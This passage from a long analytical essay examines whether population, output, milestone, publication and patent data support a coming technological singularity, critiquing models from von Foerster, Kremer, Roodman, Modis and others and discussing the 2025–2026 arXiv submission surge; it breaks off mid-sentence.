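As the date approached in the autumn of 2026, *Science* published the economist Javier Birchenall's view that the equation was a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha's essay was a reply to him. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, grouped the formula with about 280 other dated doomsday predictions and interpreted them all as records of what people feared at the time. On November 13, Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quoted the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who said von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer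 children. The equation does omit that choice, but the last page of von Foerster's paper recommends it.

### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster and colleagues had only a loose argument for why more people should mean faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He argued that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. Better ideas increase food production, which supports more people.

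Sandberg sets out the model in two equations. The first gives total output Y from the level of technology A and the population L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

Y₀ is a constant, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the fixed supply of land. Twice as many people on the same fields grow less than twice as much food. Kremer then assumes, in line with the economist Thomas Malthus, that whenever output per person rises above the minimum people need, the population grows until output per person falls back to that minimum. Output per person therefore stays constant, which requires the population to grow (1−α)/α times as fast as technology. If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 2% more people.

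The second equation, for invention, is the one Heylighen used for technology, with different letters:

dA/dt = BLA

B measures how inventive people are, and the growth rate of technology is BL, proportional to the population. Putting the two together gives

dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α]L²

which is a hyperbola with r = 2, almost exactly the law von Foerster had found by fitting. The physicist Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, also took it as established from population data that growth depends on the square of the population, so the pattern was familiar before Kremer explained it.

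The derivation assumes that people turn every gain in output into more children, so the pattern could break if they don't. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, incomes rose far above the minimum and families shrank, so the link from new ideas to population growth failed even though people kept having ideas. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model, in which population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

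An earlier model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, which Sandberg also describes, had three possible outcomes, none of which was the slowdown that actually happened. Natural resources might run out before people learned to recycle them, in which case the population would level off and probably shrink. If people learned to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth would continue for a while longer. Or the population might become so large that adding people no longer sped up invention, and hyperbolic growth would become doubly exponential.

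### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first compared the growth rate of world population with its size, using estimates from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for most of the variation in growth. His model predicts this pattern, but any history in which large populations and fast growth coincided would give a similar result.

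His second test compares regions that had the same start but different numbers of people. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the sea and cut the land bridges between Eurasia and the Americas, and between Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. The regions then had little or no contact for most of the time until European ships arrived. If ideas come from people, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

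By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which had always been in contact with one another, had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and calendars but far fewer metal tools, and about 0.4 people per square kilometre by the estimates Kremer used. Australians were hunter-gatherers, with fewer than 0.03 people per square kilometre. Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than Australians did, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

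This comparison is better evidence of cause than any curve because it does not rely on a trend over time. Five regions would fall into the predicted order by chance only once in 120 tries. But big regions also differ from small ones in other ways. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have raised both its population and its technology even without more inventors. The figures are also uncertain. Many scholars now put the American population before Columbus at around 50 million instead of Kremer's 14 million, though even that gives only 1.3 people per square kilometre and leaves the order unchanged. Estimates for Tasmania vary so widely that its density could have been below Australia's or well above it.

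Even if the test is sound, it shows only that more people produce more technology, not that r was 2 or stayed constant for twelve thousand years.

### One acceleration or several jumps

Kremer took most of his figures from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The following growth rates come from grouping those figures into long periods and using Hart's dates for the most recent rows.

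| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 million | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1800 | 265 million | 0.15% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.6% |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960–1974 | 3 billion | 2.0% |
| 1974–2022 | 4 billion | 1.4% |

Population growth clearly sped up over twelve thousand years, but the first millennium AD fits Kremer's model badly. The population was roughly twice that of the previous millennium, so it should have grown about twice as fast, but it grew at about a third of the earlier rate. Kremer attributed such gaps to shocks, including plagues and invasions, and the period does include the fall of Rome and of Han China. But if any slow century can be attributed to a shock, the model is hard to refute with this kind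 of data.

Older population figures are less certain. Nobody counted people in 5000 BC, so scholars estimate how many people a square kilometre could feed with the farming or hunting methods of the time, and multiply by the area they think people occupied. If they assume that better methods supported denser populations, they build part of Kremer's theory into the data used to test it.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient data are too poor to show steady acceleration before modern times, and that the industrial revolution may account for most of the pattern. Suppose a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year for 1,700 years and then, because of the steam engine, by 1% a year for 200 years. It reaches about 550 million when growth speeds up and about 4 billion at the end. If you plot growth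 rate against population size, a fitted line slopes upwards because the small populations all grew slowly and the large ones all grew fast, even though size had no effect on growth within either period.

The table doesn't support a single jump either, since growth was already about thirty times faster in the last millennium BC than it had been before 5000 BC. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a few jumps instead. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) he fitted a series of exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over two million years. In a later article he estimated doubling times of about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Each period multiplied output by a few hundred before a faster one began.

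Hanson's account has no finite-time singularity, but it allows for another jump in the growth rate, which he thought the series "weakly suggests" could come within a century. Growth became nearly 280 times faster with the change from hunting to farming, and about 60 times faster with the change from farming to industry. If another jump sped up growth by similar factors, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. His caution is justified, because two past jumps are very little evidence for predicting the date or size of a third.

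Hanson's account and Kremer's hyperbola differ on growth between jumps. Within the farming period, the growth rate should be flat on Hanson's view but climb steadily on Kremer's. The table shows the rate rising, falling and rising again, but the errors in the early figures are large enough to hide either pattern, so methods for comparing fits can do little to separate the two views.

### Roodman's fit to world output

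In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built random shocks into his equation for world output. Von Foerster had drawn one smooth curve and treated each estimate's distance from it as a separate error, but a plague that kills a third of the population leaves fewer people for generations. In Roodman's equation, shocks strike all the time and each changes the starting point for what follows. Apart from the shocks, the growth rate of output depends on a power of its level, and Roodman estimated from the data whether that power is positive (super-exponential growth), zero (exponential) or negative.

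He fitted the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and got a positive power. He then ran the equation forward many times with different random shocks. Output became infinite in nearly all the runs, at a median date of 2047.

Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of recent decades suggests, not as a forecast that output would become infinite. He showed that adding natural resources to the model could make output collapse instead.

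He also compared each period with what the model predicted when fitted only to earlier data. Output grew faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and has grown more slowly than predicted in recent decades. The first result fits Hanson's jumps at least as well as it fits a hyperbola. The second matters more for dating the singularity, because the recent figures are by far the most accurate. Von Foerster's hyperbola pointed to 2026 and Roodman's to 2047. The two describe different quantities, so the comparison is rough, but the predicted date moved about twenty years later after sixty years of new data, which is what you would expect if the acceleration had stopped.

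Ancient output figures have the same problem as ancient population figures. For most of history there are no records of output, so economists estimate it by multiplying the estimated population by an income per person close to the minimum for survival. Roodman's output series therefore mostly repeats the population series until a few centuries ago.

Defenders of the hyperbola have a good answer to the recent slowdown. Kremer's model predicts that growth will slow once families stop getting larger as incomes rise. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, dates the break in the trend to around 1970. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the singularity was cancelled that year and suggests that AI could bring it back by letting people turn money into researchers without first raising children.

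This answer preserves the explanation but undermines the predicted dates. If the hyperbola depended on a link that broke around 1970, extending it past 1970 gives no reason to expect a singularity in 2026, 2047 or any other year. The case for a new acceleration requires evidence that AI systems can replace the missing researchers, which ancient population data cannot provide.

### Lists of milestones

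Some writers have tried to measure progress by listing the great turning points of history and looking at the time between them, instead of counting people or output.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted events from the origin of life to the personal computer on a chart with two logarithmic axes. One axis showed how long ago each event happened, and the other showed the time until the next one. The points fell close to a straight line running down towards the present. He called the events paradigm shifts and presented the line as evidence for his law of accelerating returns.

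Many of the dates came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. For a 2002 paper on the growth of complexity, he had gathered lists of turning points from sources including Carl Sagan, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He identified 28 "canonical milestones" where dates from several lists clustered. The last few were the industrial revolution, modern physics around 1900, a single milestone around 1950 for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, and the internet around 1995.

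The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made his own list of about twenty turning points, starting four billion years ago. He reported in 2005 that each gap was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite total, so the series has a finite-time singularity, which Panov dated to 2004, give or take 15 years. For example, if 1,000 years remained before the singularity, the next turning point would come after 625 years, the one after it 234 years later and the third after another 88.

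Andrey Korotayev, whose population equations Heylighen borrowed, reanalysed both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He converted the gaps between turning points into the number of turning points per year and fitted a hyperbola to each list. Both fits were extremely close. They placed the singularity in 2029 for the list Kurzweil had taken from Modis and in 2027 for Panov's.

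Korotayev noticed how near these dates are to von Foerster's 2026.87. He interprets them as roughly the time when the long acceleration gives way to slower growth, and does not expect anything to become infinite. But two analyses of the same list, one of them Panov's own, gave dates 23 years apart, so an agreement to within two or three years is partly luck. The population had also stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola decades before Korotayev wrote, so it is odd to look for confirmation of the date it gives.

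### Whether memory alone could produce the curve

Critics object that people remember recent events in much finer detail than distant ones. For example, Panov's list of roughly twenty turning points in the four-billion-year history of life includes the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. This was important to a Russian writing in 2005, but historians in the year 5000 might not mention it.

Suppose nothing accelerates and something notable always happens every five years. A historian makes a list by picking one event from the last ten years, one from the last hundred, one from the last thousand and one from the last ten thousand. Say the events are 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 years old. Another historian, who lived 500 years earlier, used the same method.

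| | List made in 1500 | List made in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 3500 BC | 3000 BC |
| Second event | 1000 | 1500 |
| Third event | 1450 | 1950 |
| Fourth event | 1495 | 1995 |
| Gaps in years, roughly | 4,500, 450 and 45 | 4,500, 450 and 45 |
| Date of the singularity | 1500 | 2000 |

Each gap is ten times shorter than the last. If this continues, the next gaps are 4.5 years, 0.45 years and so on, which add up to five years, so the singularity falls five years after the fourth event. Both historians find an acceleration towards a singularity and date it to the year in which they are writing.

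The writer Kevin Kelly had made much the same complaint in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil's axes make the problem worse because, if an event's age determines the gap to the next event, the gap can reach zero only at age zero, which is the present.

So the singularity date may depend on when the list was written. Panov published in 2005 and found 2004. Henry Adams, who divided history into phases in 1909, found 1921. Korotayev's dates fit this pattern less well, since they are about thirty years later than the last events on the lists he used. A better test would be to fit lists of turning points written in 1800 and 1900 in the same way. Singularity dates near 1800 and 1900 would indicate that the curve appears because people remember recent events better, while dates in the 2020s would indicate that history itself is accelerating.

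Kurzweil's defence is that fifteen lists by different people, including specialists with no interest in a singularity, all show the same trend. Combining the lists does average out individual quirks, such as when one author favours the printing press and another ignores it. But it cannot remove a bias that all the authors share, and they are all modern people who learned from much the same textbooks. If fifteen historians in the invented world each picked different events from the same four stretches of time, their combined list would show the same false acceleration, and the smoother curve would make it more convincing.

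The distant past provides a better defence of the acceleration. Life consisted only of single cells for roughly two billion years, and stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years. Fossils and tools are physical evidence, so forgetting cannot plausibly explain these long gaps. The acceleration from gaps of a billion years to gaps of a few centuries is therefore at least partly real. However, memory could easily distort the record of the last few hundred years, which determines the estimated date of the singularity.

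### Modis's own reading

Modis, whose dates Kurzweil used, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, so shorter gaps mean more change per milestone. Both an exponential curve and the first half of a logistic process could describe the result. In a logistic process, change peaks midway and then declines. Modis preferred the logistic version because natural growth processes generally run into limits, and Sandberg therefore lists him under the inflexion-point definition of the singularity.

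On that reading, change peaked around 2000 and milestones should now be getting further apart. The end of his own list gives this some support, because the gaps between milestones had almost stopped shrinking. The gap from the industrial revolution to modern physics was about 125 years, and the next two were 50 and 45 years.

The exponential and logistic curves make different predictions, which Modis revisited in *Links between entropy, complexity, and the technological singularity* (2022). He wrote that the exponential trend would have produced five new milestones since his original study, but he could see none. His logistic curve puts the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

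Modis himself judged whether any milestones had occurred, though, and his method depends on several lists agreeing about what mattered, which authors tend to do only some time after the event. When he wrote, few people would have considered the language models of the day as important as the steam engine, but many more would now. If future lists include a milestone for AI in the early 2020s, it will have come about ten years earlier than Modis's curve predicts and more than ten years later than the exponential trend predicted.

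## Counting publications and patents

Every list of milestones depends on somebody's judgement of what mattered. Counting publications or patents removes that judgement, because each one has equal weight. Publishers and patent offices have also kept yearly records for a long time. But a paper nobody reads counts as much as the paper that described the structure of DNA. Both counts are proxies, mainly for recorded knowledge.

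### Price's doubling and his doomsday

In 1947 Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, was looking after a complete set of the Royal Society's journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. He stacked the volumes by decade and noticed that their number doubled about every 15 years. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price later counted journals in general and found that their number doubled every 10 to 15 years from the early eighteenth century to the early 1960s.

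In 1965 Price put the growth rate at about 7% a year, which he equated with a tenfold increase every half century and a millionfold increase in 300 years. But those increases require only 4.7% a year, with a doubling every 15 years. At 7% a year the literature doubles about every ten years, as calculated in the blog post *a marker is put* (2007), and grows some 650 million times as large in 300 years. Price's figures are therefore best taken as a rough range.

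Price did not think this growth could last. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* he observed that science had already grown by five powers of ten. Growth by another two would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History). He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. A hundredfold increase takes 100 years if science doubles every 15 years and 66 if it doubles every ten. Price's doomsday was the point by which exponential growth had to stop, whereas von Foerster's, published three years earlier, was the date at which a formula became infinite. Price expected growth to level off along a logistic curve. The foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, treats that levelling off as more important than the exponential growth before it.

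In an early paper, Price found that publications in one small field doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, and then increased linearly. But researchers can leave a crowded field for a new one, so growth can slow in each field while science as a whole grows steadily.

Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted in Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science*, found that scientific publications as a whole were still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction that growth would level off. But he allowed until about 2063 for this to happen, so it's too early to say he was wrong.

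### Three and a half centuries of papers

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines data from Dimensions, Microsoft Academic, Scopus and Web of Science. Only Dimensions reaches back to the first scientific journals in 1665. The others start in 1800, 1861 and 1900, so the paper estimates their missing years from the databases that cover them. Each year's figure counts all publications up to the end of that year, so it measures a stock. A single exponential fitted to the whole record to 2018 gives a growth rate of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years, not far from Price's 15.

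They then allowed the growth rate to change, and let the data choose the dates.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Bornmann and colleagues connect the fast second period with the Industrial Revolution and the slow third one with two depressions and two world wars. British publications also grew unevenly, by 6.8% a year after the Second World War, 8.65% between 1959 and 1983, and 6.4% after that.

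Price's logistic curve fitted the full record worse than a single exponential did, judged by the Bayesian information criterion, but fitted slightly better in the physical and technical sciences. In both cases, an exponential split into several periods fitted far better than the logistic curve.

The team did not fit a hyperbola, but their figures allow a rough check. Between the middle of the 1815–1881 period and the middle of the latest one, the stock of publications grew more than 400-fold. In the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, even an r of 1.1 would have raised the growth rate from 5.6% to about 10% over that time, but the actual rate fell to 5.1%. So for the past two centuries the series is exponential, with a growth rate that fell and then rose again. It looks faster than exponential only if you include the years before 1800, where the data come from one database and rely heavily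 on estimates.

The models explain over 99% of the variation, but almost any sensible curve would fit well, because a running total can only rise and does so smoothly. Some of the breaks may also come from changes in what the databases cover. In the technical sciences, the fitted growth rate between 1793 and 1810 is 22.78% a year, or a 33-fold increase in 17 years. Bornmann and colleagues don't explain this. A change in coverage around 1800 seems more likely than a scientific boom of that size during the Napoleonic Wars.

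An earlier paper with the same title, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), seems to show real acceleration. Bornmann and Mutz sorted the 756 million references in Web of Science's 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 by the year of the work cited. The number of references to each year's work grew by 0.45% a year up to 1753, 2.35% a year from then to 1926, and 8.13% a year from then to 2000. If references are a fair proxy for publications, the growth rate of publications rose about eighteenfold.

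Scientists prefer to cite recent work. Suppose the world published exactly 1,000 papers every year, and each additional year of age made a paper 5% less likely to be cited. Sorted by year, the references would increase by about 5% a year towards the present, even though science had not grown. Bornmann and Mutz accept that this ageing makes their method overstate growth. Lists of milestones have the same bias towards the recent past. When Bornmann and Mutz counted publications instead of references, they found growth of 2.96% a year, which gives a doubling time of 23.7 years. This is much longer than the 14 years in the later study, although the periods overlap, because Web of Science is more selective and because they counted each year's output instead of the running total.

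### The "knowledge doubling curve"

Speakers and writers who want a more dramatic figure often use the "knowledge doubling curve", which they usually credit to the architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller, citing his 1981 book *Critical Path*. In the popular version, human knowledge doubled about every hundred years until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War, now doubles every 12 or 13 months, and will soon double every 12 hours.

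Fuller died in 1983, so he can't be responsible for the recent part of the curve. The 12-hour figure spread through David Russell Schilling's 2013 article on the website Industry Tap, which attributed the forecast to IBM. IBM had made a similar forecast in a 2006 paper on data storage, but it was that the world's stored information would double every 11 hours by 2010. The steepest part of the popular curve therefore comes from switching from knowledge to stored data, which includes every copy of the same file.

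The earlier points have no visible support either, since the popular version gives no unit of knowledge and no data series. Publication counts do not match it, because they doubled every 12.6 years for most of the nineteenth century, when knowledge supposedly took 100 years to double. Nothing could double every 12 hours for long. Within five months, a single bit of data doubling at that rate would become more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

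### What a count of papers misses

A publication database can grow because scientists publish more or because its owner adds existing journals. Bornmann and Mutz cite work by Carolin Michels and Ulrich Schmoch, who separated the two causes in Web of Science for 2000 to 2008. The number of articles rose by 34%, but only 17 percentage points came from the growth of science, and the rest came from wider coverage of existing journals. Over eight years, a 34% rise implies a doubling time of 19 years, while a 17% rise implies 35 years.

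The number of papers can also grow because there are more researchers. Bornmann and colleagues interpret their results using a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, which followed more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998. Scientists' lists of publications had got longer, but so had the lists of authors on each paper. If four people write one paper each and put all four names on every paper, each of them has four publications, but there are still only four papers. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found that the average scientist published no more than before, and in most cases less. The exponential growth of the literature therefore came largely from an increase in the number of researchers. This fits Kremer's view that more people have more ideas, but it isn't evidence that existing knowledge makes each researcher faster.

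What counts as a publication has also changed. For its first hundred years, the *Philosophical Transactions* consisted largely of letters that the editor chose to print. Today universities and funders reward long publication lists, which encourages researchers to cut a study into the smallest pieces a journal will accept. This practice, known as "salami slicing", inflates publication counts. In wartime, the counts understate research because governments put scientists to work on secret projects and fewer papers are published.

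These distortions don't have much effect on the shape of the curve if they stay constant. If every study had always produced three papers, the count would be three times too high, but its growth rate would be correct. False acceleration comes from a change in the distortion, and since 2023 researchers have had a new tool that makes papers much easier to write.

### The surge of 2025 and 2026

The clearest record of this change comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by an average of just under 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the next two.

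This looks like hyperbolic growth, because one doubling took a little under eight years and the next took two. If each doubling kept taking a quarter as long as the one before, the next would take six months and the one after that six weeks, and submissions would become infinite in May 2027. Nobody expects that, but it shows how easy it is to extrapolate a finite-time singularity from three accurate numbers.

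On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one day more than September, so the daily number rose by only about 1%. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns.

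This surge comes partly from more papers per person, unlike the growth that Fanelli and Larivière studied. Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories and says AI tools are helping to drive it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers. arXiv complains of salami slicing, "thin papers of narrow scope" and dense texts written by AI. Its volunteer moderators reject some of these submissions, but the figures still count them.

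Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, tried to measure how much language models had added to the number of papers. They followed authors on three preprint sites and noted when their abstracts began to look like a model's work. From then on, those authors posted about a third more papers on arXiv than similar authors who showed no such signs, and over half more on the two other sites, which cover biology and the social sciences. Some of them may have turned to a model because they already had more to write up. Quality also became harder to judge, because more elaborate prose went with a better chance of acceptance by a journal or conference for papers written without a model, but a worse chance for those written with one. A gain of a third per user can't double the total number of papers, but the data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out whole analyses.

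Invented references are one sign of careless use. Researchers at Columbia University checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for a study in *The Lancet*, which ChatAI summarises. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited a source that doesn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase in roughly three years. Even then, more than 99.6% of papers had no detected fake references. The measure catches only the crudest failures, so it can't show how many of the other papers are worth reading.

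The biologist Prachee Avasthi objects to treating the surge as waste. In a post drafted with the AI model Claude, Avasthi (2026) writes that a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can get from a question to a result in days instead of months. In her view, the cap ties the speed of science to the free time of volunteers. She has a point, since a limit on submissions makes the count even less informative about how much research people are doing. She also reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years, though a booming field would have grown quickly even if nobody had used AI to write papers.

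Whether knowledge is growing faster depends on the share of submissions that add to it, which nobody has measured. Suppose that share was 80% in September 2024. If it was 50% in September 2026, the number of useful submissions rose by 23%, or about 11% a year, which is hardly faster than before the surge. If it was 41%, the number did not rise. OpenAI's October release of mathematics shows that some of the new output is excellent, but its 722 papers would make up less than 2% of a month's submissions to arXiv, and 722 thin papers would add just as much to the count.

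The surge shows that recorded text is growing faster, and probably that results are growing somewhat faster too, but it doesn't show that knowledge is doubling every two years. If papers have become easier to write, their number could rise once to a new level and then return to its old growth rate. Two years of data fit a one-time rise as well as a lasting acceleration.

### Inventions as combinations of earlier ones

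A more specific theory, inspired by patents, is that progress might accelerate because inventors often combine existing things, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things. Ten inventions make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) modeled new inventions as combinations of earlier ones and compared the model with patents filed in the United States between 1835 and 2010. If N is the number of inventions so far and every pair is equally likely to produce a new one, N grows at a rate proportional to N². This is the general growth equation with r = 2, so N follows a hyperbola.

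The record fits that pattern only at the end. Solé and colleagues plotted the speed of growth against the total and found three periods with different slopes. During the Industrial Revolution the slope, r, was about 1, which means exponential growth. It was about ½, or slower than exponential, in a long middle period that included the Great Depression and both world wars, and about 2 in the last decades. They fitted a hyperbola to the years after 1980, and the best fit had a singularity in 2027.

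They admit that deciding which years to include is far from simple, and the choice matters a great deal here because the two earlier stretches would give no singularity. The last exponent is also uncertain, since it is 2 in the paper's text but 3/2 in a caption. For a given level and growth rate, lowering the exponent from 2 to 3/2 doubles the time left, so a singularity 17 years after the end of the data would move to 34 years after it, in 2044.

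Patent data since 2010 rule out the 2027 date. The US patent office numbers its patents consecutively, and it reached number 8 million in 2011 and number 12 million in 2024, an increase of 50%. Under the fitted curve, the total would have more than quadrupled in that time. The numbers count patents granted rather than applications, but this can't explain such a large gap.

### How ageing removes the singularity

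Solé and colleagues focus more on the conditions under which a singularity occurs than on its date. Their basic model assumes that old inventions are as likely as recent ones to be used in new inventions. They relax this assumption by making inventions less likely to be used as they age, and they also let each new invention combine k earlier ones instead of two.

In one version, old inventions fade slowly and never quite drop out. An invention's usefulness falls in proportion to n^(−γ), where n is the number of newer inventions and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of ageing. With γ = ½, an invention that 100 others have followed is a tenth as useful as one that a single invention has followed. The total then obeys

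dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

A singularity occurs if the exponent is above 1, so k must be larger than 1/(1 − γ). Combining more things at a time can therefore offset faster ageing. If γ is 0.6, for example, the exponent is 0.8 when inventors combine two things at a time, and growth is slower than exponential, but when they combine three, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic.

In the other version, an invention's usefulness falls exponentially, by the same proportion each time a new invention arrives. However large N becomes, inventors can draw only on a pool of roughly constant size, so they produce a constant number of inventions a year and the total grows linearly. At the ageing rate Solé and colleagues use as an illustration, the pool never exceeds the equivalent of 500,000 fresh inventions. They compare the obsolete inventions to an expanding black hole, because those inside it can no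 longer combine with anything outside.

While N is still small compared with the pool, hardly anything is obsolete and the curve follows a hyperbola. A hyperbola fitted at that stage would fit the data well but predict a singularity that does not occur.

Both versions measure an invention's age by the number of newer inventions, and the second result depends on this. If an invention instead lost half its usefulness every twenty calendar years, a singularity would still be possible, because once inventions arrived fast enough, almost all of them would be too recent to have lost much usefulness. It's not obvious which measure of age is right, since some technologies go out of date because better ones replace them, and others because the people who understood them retire.

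### A model with brakes

In July 2026 Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, proposed an equation for v, the amount of knowledge that a civilisation produces each year:

dv/dt = av²(1 − bv) − cv

The term av² stands for self-reinforcement, since existing knowledge helps to produce more. On its own, it would make v infinite in a finite time. The factor (1 − bv) stands for limits on energy, money and the environment, and it stops all growth when v reaches 1/b. The last term, cv, stands for losses from technologies becoming obsolete and from people wasting effort on filtering out false or useless information.

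The outcome depends on the balance between these forces. If a is smaller than 4bc, production falls to zero from any starting point. If a is larger, production dies out when it starts below a threshold and settles at a constant level when it starts above it. At that constant level, the stock of knowledge grows linearly. Nothing becomes infinite in either case.

Dolgonosov fitted the equation to applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor begin seeking patents in many countries with one filing. These applications are only a small part of the world's total. They rose quickly in the 2000s and levelled off around 2020. The fitted curve follows them from 1998 up to a ceiling of about 290,000 a year.

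The fit is weak evidence for the theory. Many S-shaped curves can fit a quarter-century of data that rises and then flattens, and Dolgonosov doesn't compare his with any of them. He sets c by assuming that a technology lasts about a hundred years. His curve also starts in 1900 with 15,000 applications a year, although the treaty system did not open until 1978. He can start it earlier because he treats applications as a stand-in for all knowledge production, but he has no data to check the curve against for those decades. The starting value matters because his constants put the threshold for survival at about 12,500 a year. If it were one fifth lower, his model would show civilisation's knowledge production dying out.

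Dolgonosov expects AI to end the plateau by raising a, and calls this a phase transition. But he also expects AI to use more energy and produce more noise, which would raise b and c. Until somebody measures these coefficients separately, the model is consistent with a rise in applications, a continued plateau or a fall. He says the data needed to calibrate the full version don't exist yet.

He found it hard to imagine what could slow the flow of papers into arXiv, apart from limited storage or some kind of filtering, which he thought would defeat the purpose of the site. Less than three months later, arXiv introduced its cap because moderators' attention was scarce. This fits his broader prediction that checking new knowledge will become harder than producing it.

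### What moves the patent totals

Patent applications worldwide were still growing in 2024, but applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty had stopped growing, although both are meant to measure invention. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that administers the treaty and collects both figures, counted about 3.7 million applications worldwide in 2024, nearly 5% more than in 2023. Treaty applications came to about 274,000, slightly fewer than in 2021.

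China accounts for roughly four fifths of the growth in the world's patent applications between 2010 and 2024. Its patent office received some 390,000 of the world total of about 2 million in 2010, and about 1.8 million applications in 2024. In the rest of the world, applications rose by about a fifth over those fourteen years, or a little over 1% a year.

Chinese research spending grew greatly over the same period, and many of these patents protect real inventions. But local governments had also been paying people to apply since around 1999, and some applicants could make a profit on patents with no other use. When the authorities began to favour quality over numbers, China's applications fell by 9% in 2019. This reduced the world total by 3%, its first fall in a decade, although nothing suggests that people invented less that year. In 2021 the government told local authorities to stop subsidising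 applications by mid-year and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025.

Law and business strategy have had similar effects in the United States. In 1982 Congress created a new appeals court for patent cases, which turned out to favour patent owners. The economists Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found that semiconductor companies roughly doubled the number of patents they obtained per dollar of research between 1982 and 1992, even though research managers in the industry had rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention in earlier surveys by other researchers. The companies wanted large collections of patents to bargain with, so that a rival who sued them would face a suit in return. The rise that Solé and colleagues fitted with a hyperbola began in the same decade.

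## Measuring how much new knowledge research adds

A court ruling can double the number of patents without adding to knowledge, so some researchers try to estimate how much each document contributes. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), a group based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, did this using only citations for 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. They concluded that knowledge grew by about the same amount every year while the number of publications grew exponentially. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of knowledge has been falling for a century.

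### An index built from citations

*Quantifying knowledge from the perspective of information structurization* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the knowledge quantification index, which measures knowledge as order in a citation network. The index is the difference between two entropies. Entropy here is the average number of binary digits, or bits, needed to identify one paper.

You can label four papers 00, 01, 10 and 11, using two bits each. If citations tie them into two pairs, you can write the first digit once per pair instead of once per paper, much as everyone in a town shares the first part of a postal code. The labels then take six digits instead of eight, or 1.5 bits per paper. This lower figure is the structural entropy, and the half bit saved per paper is the index.

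In a real network, a paper belongs to the family of every work it cites, and the algorithm divides it equally among them. The index adds up the following quantity for every paper α and every work β that α cites:

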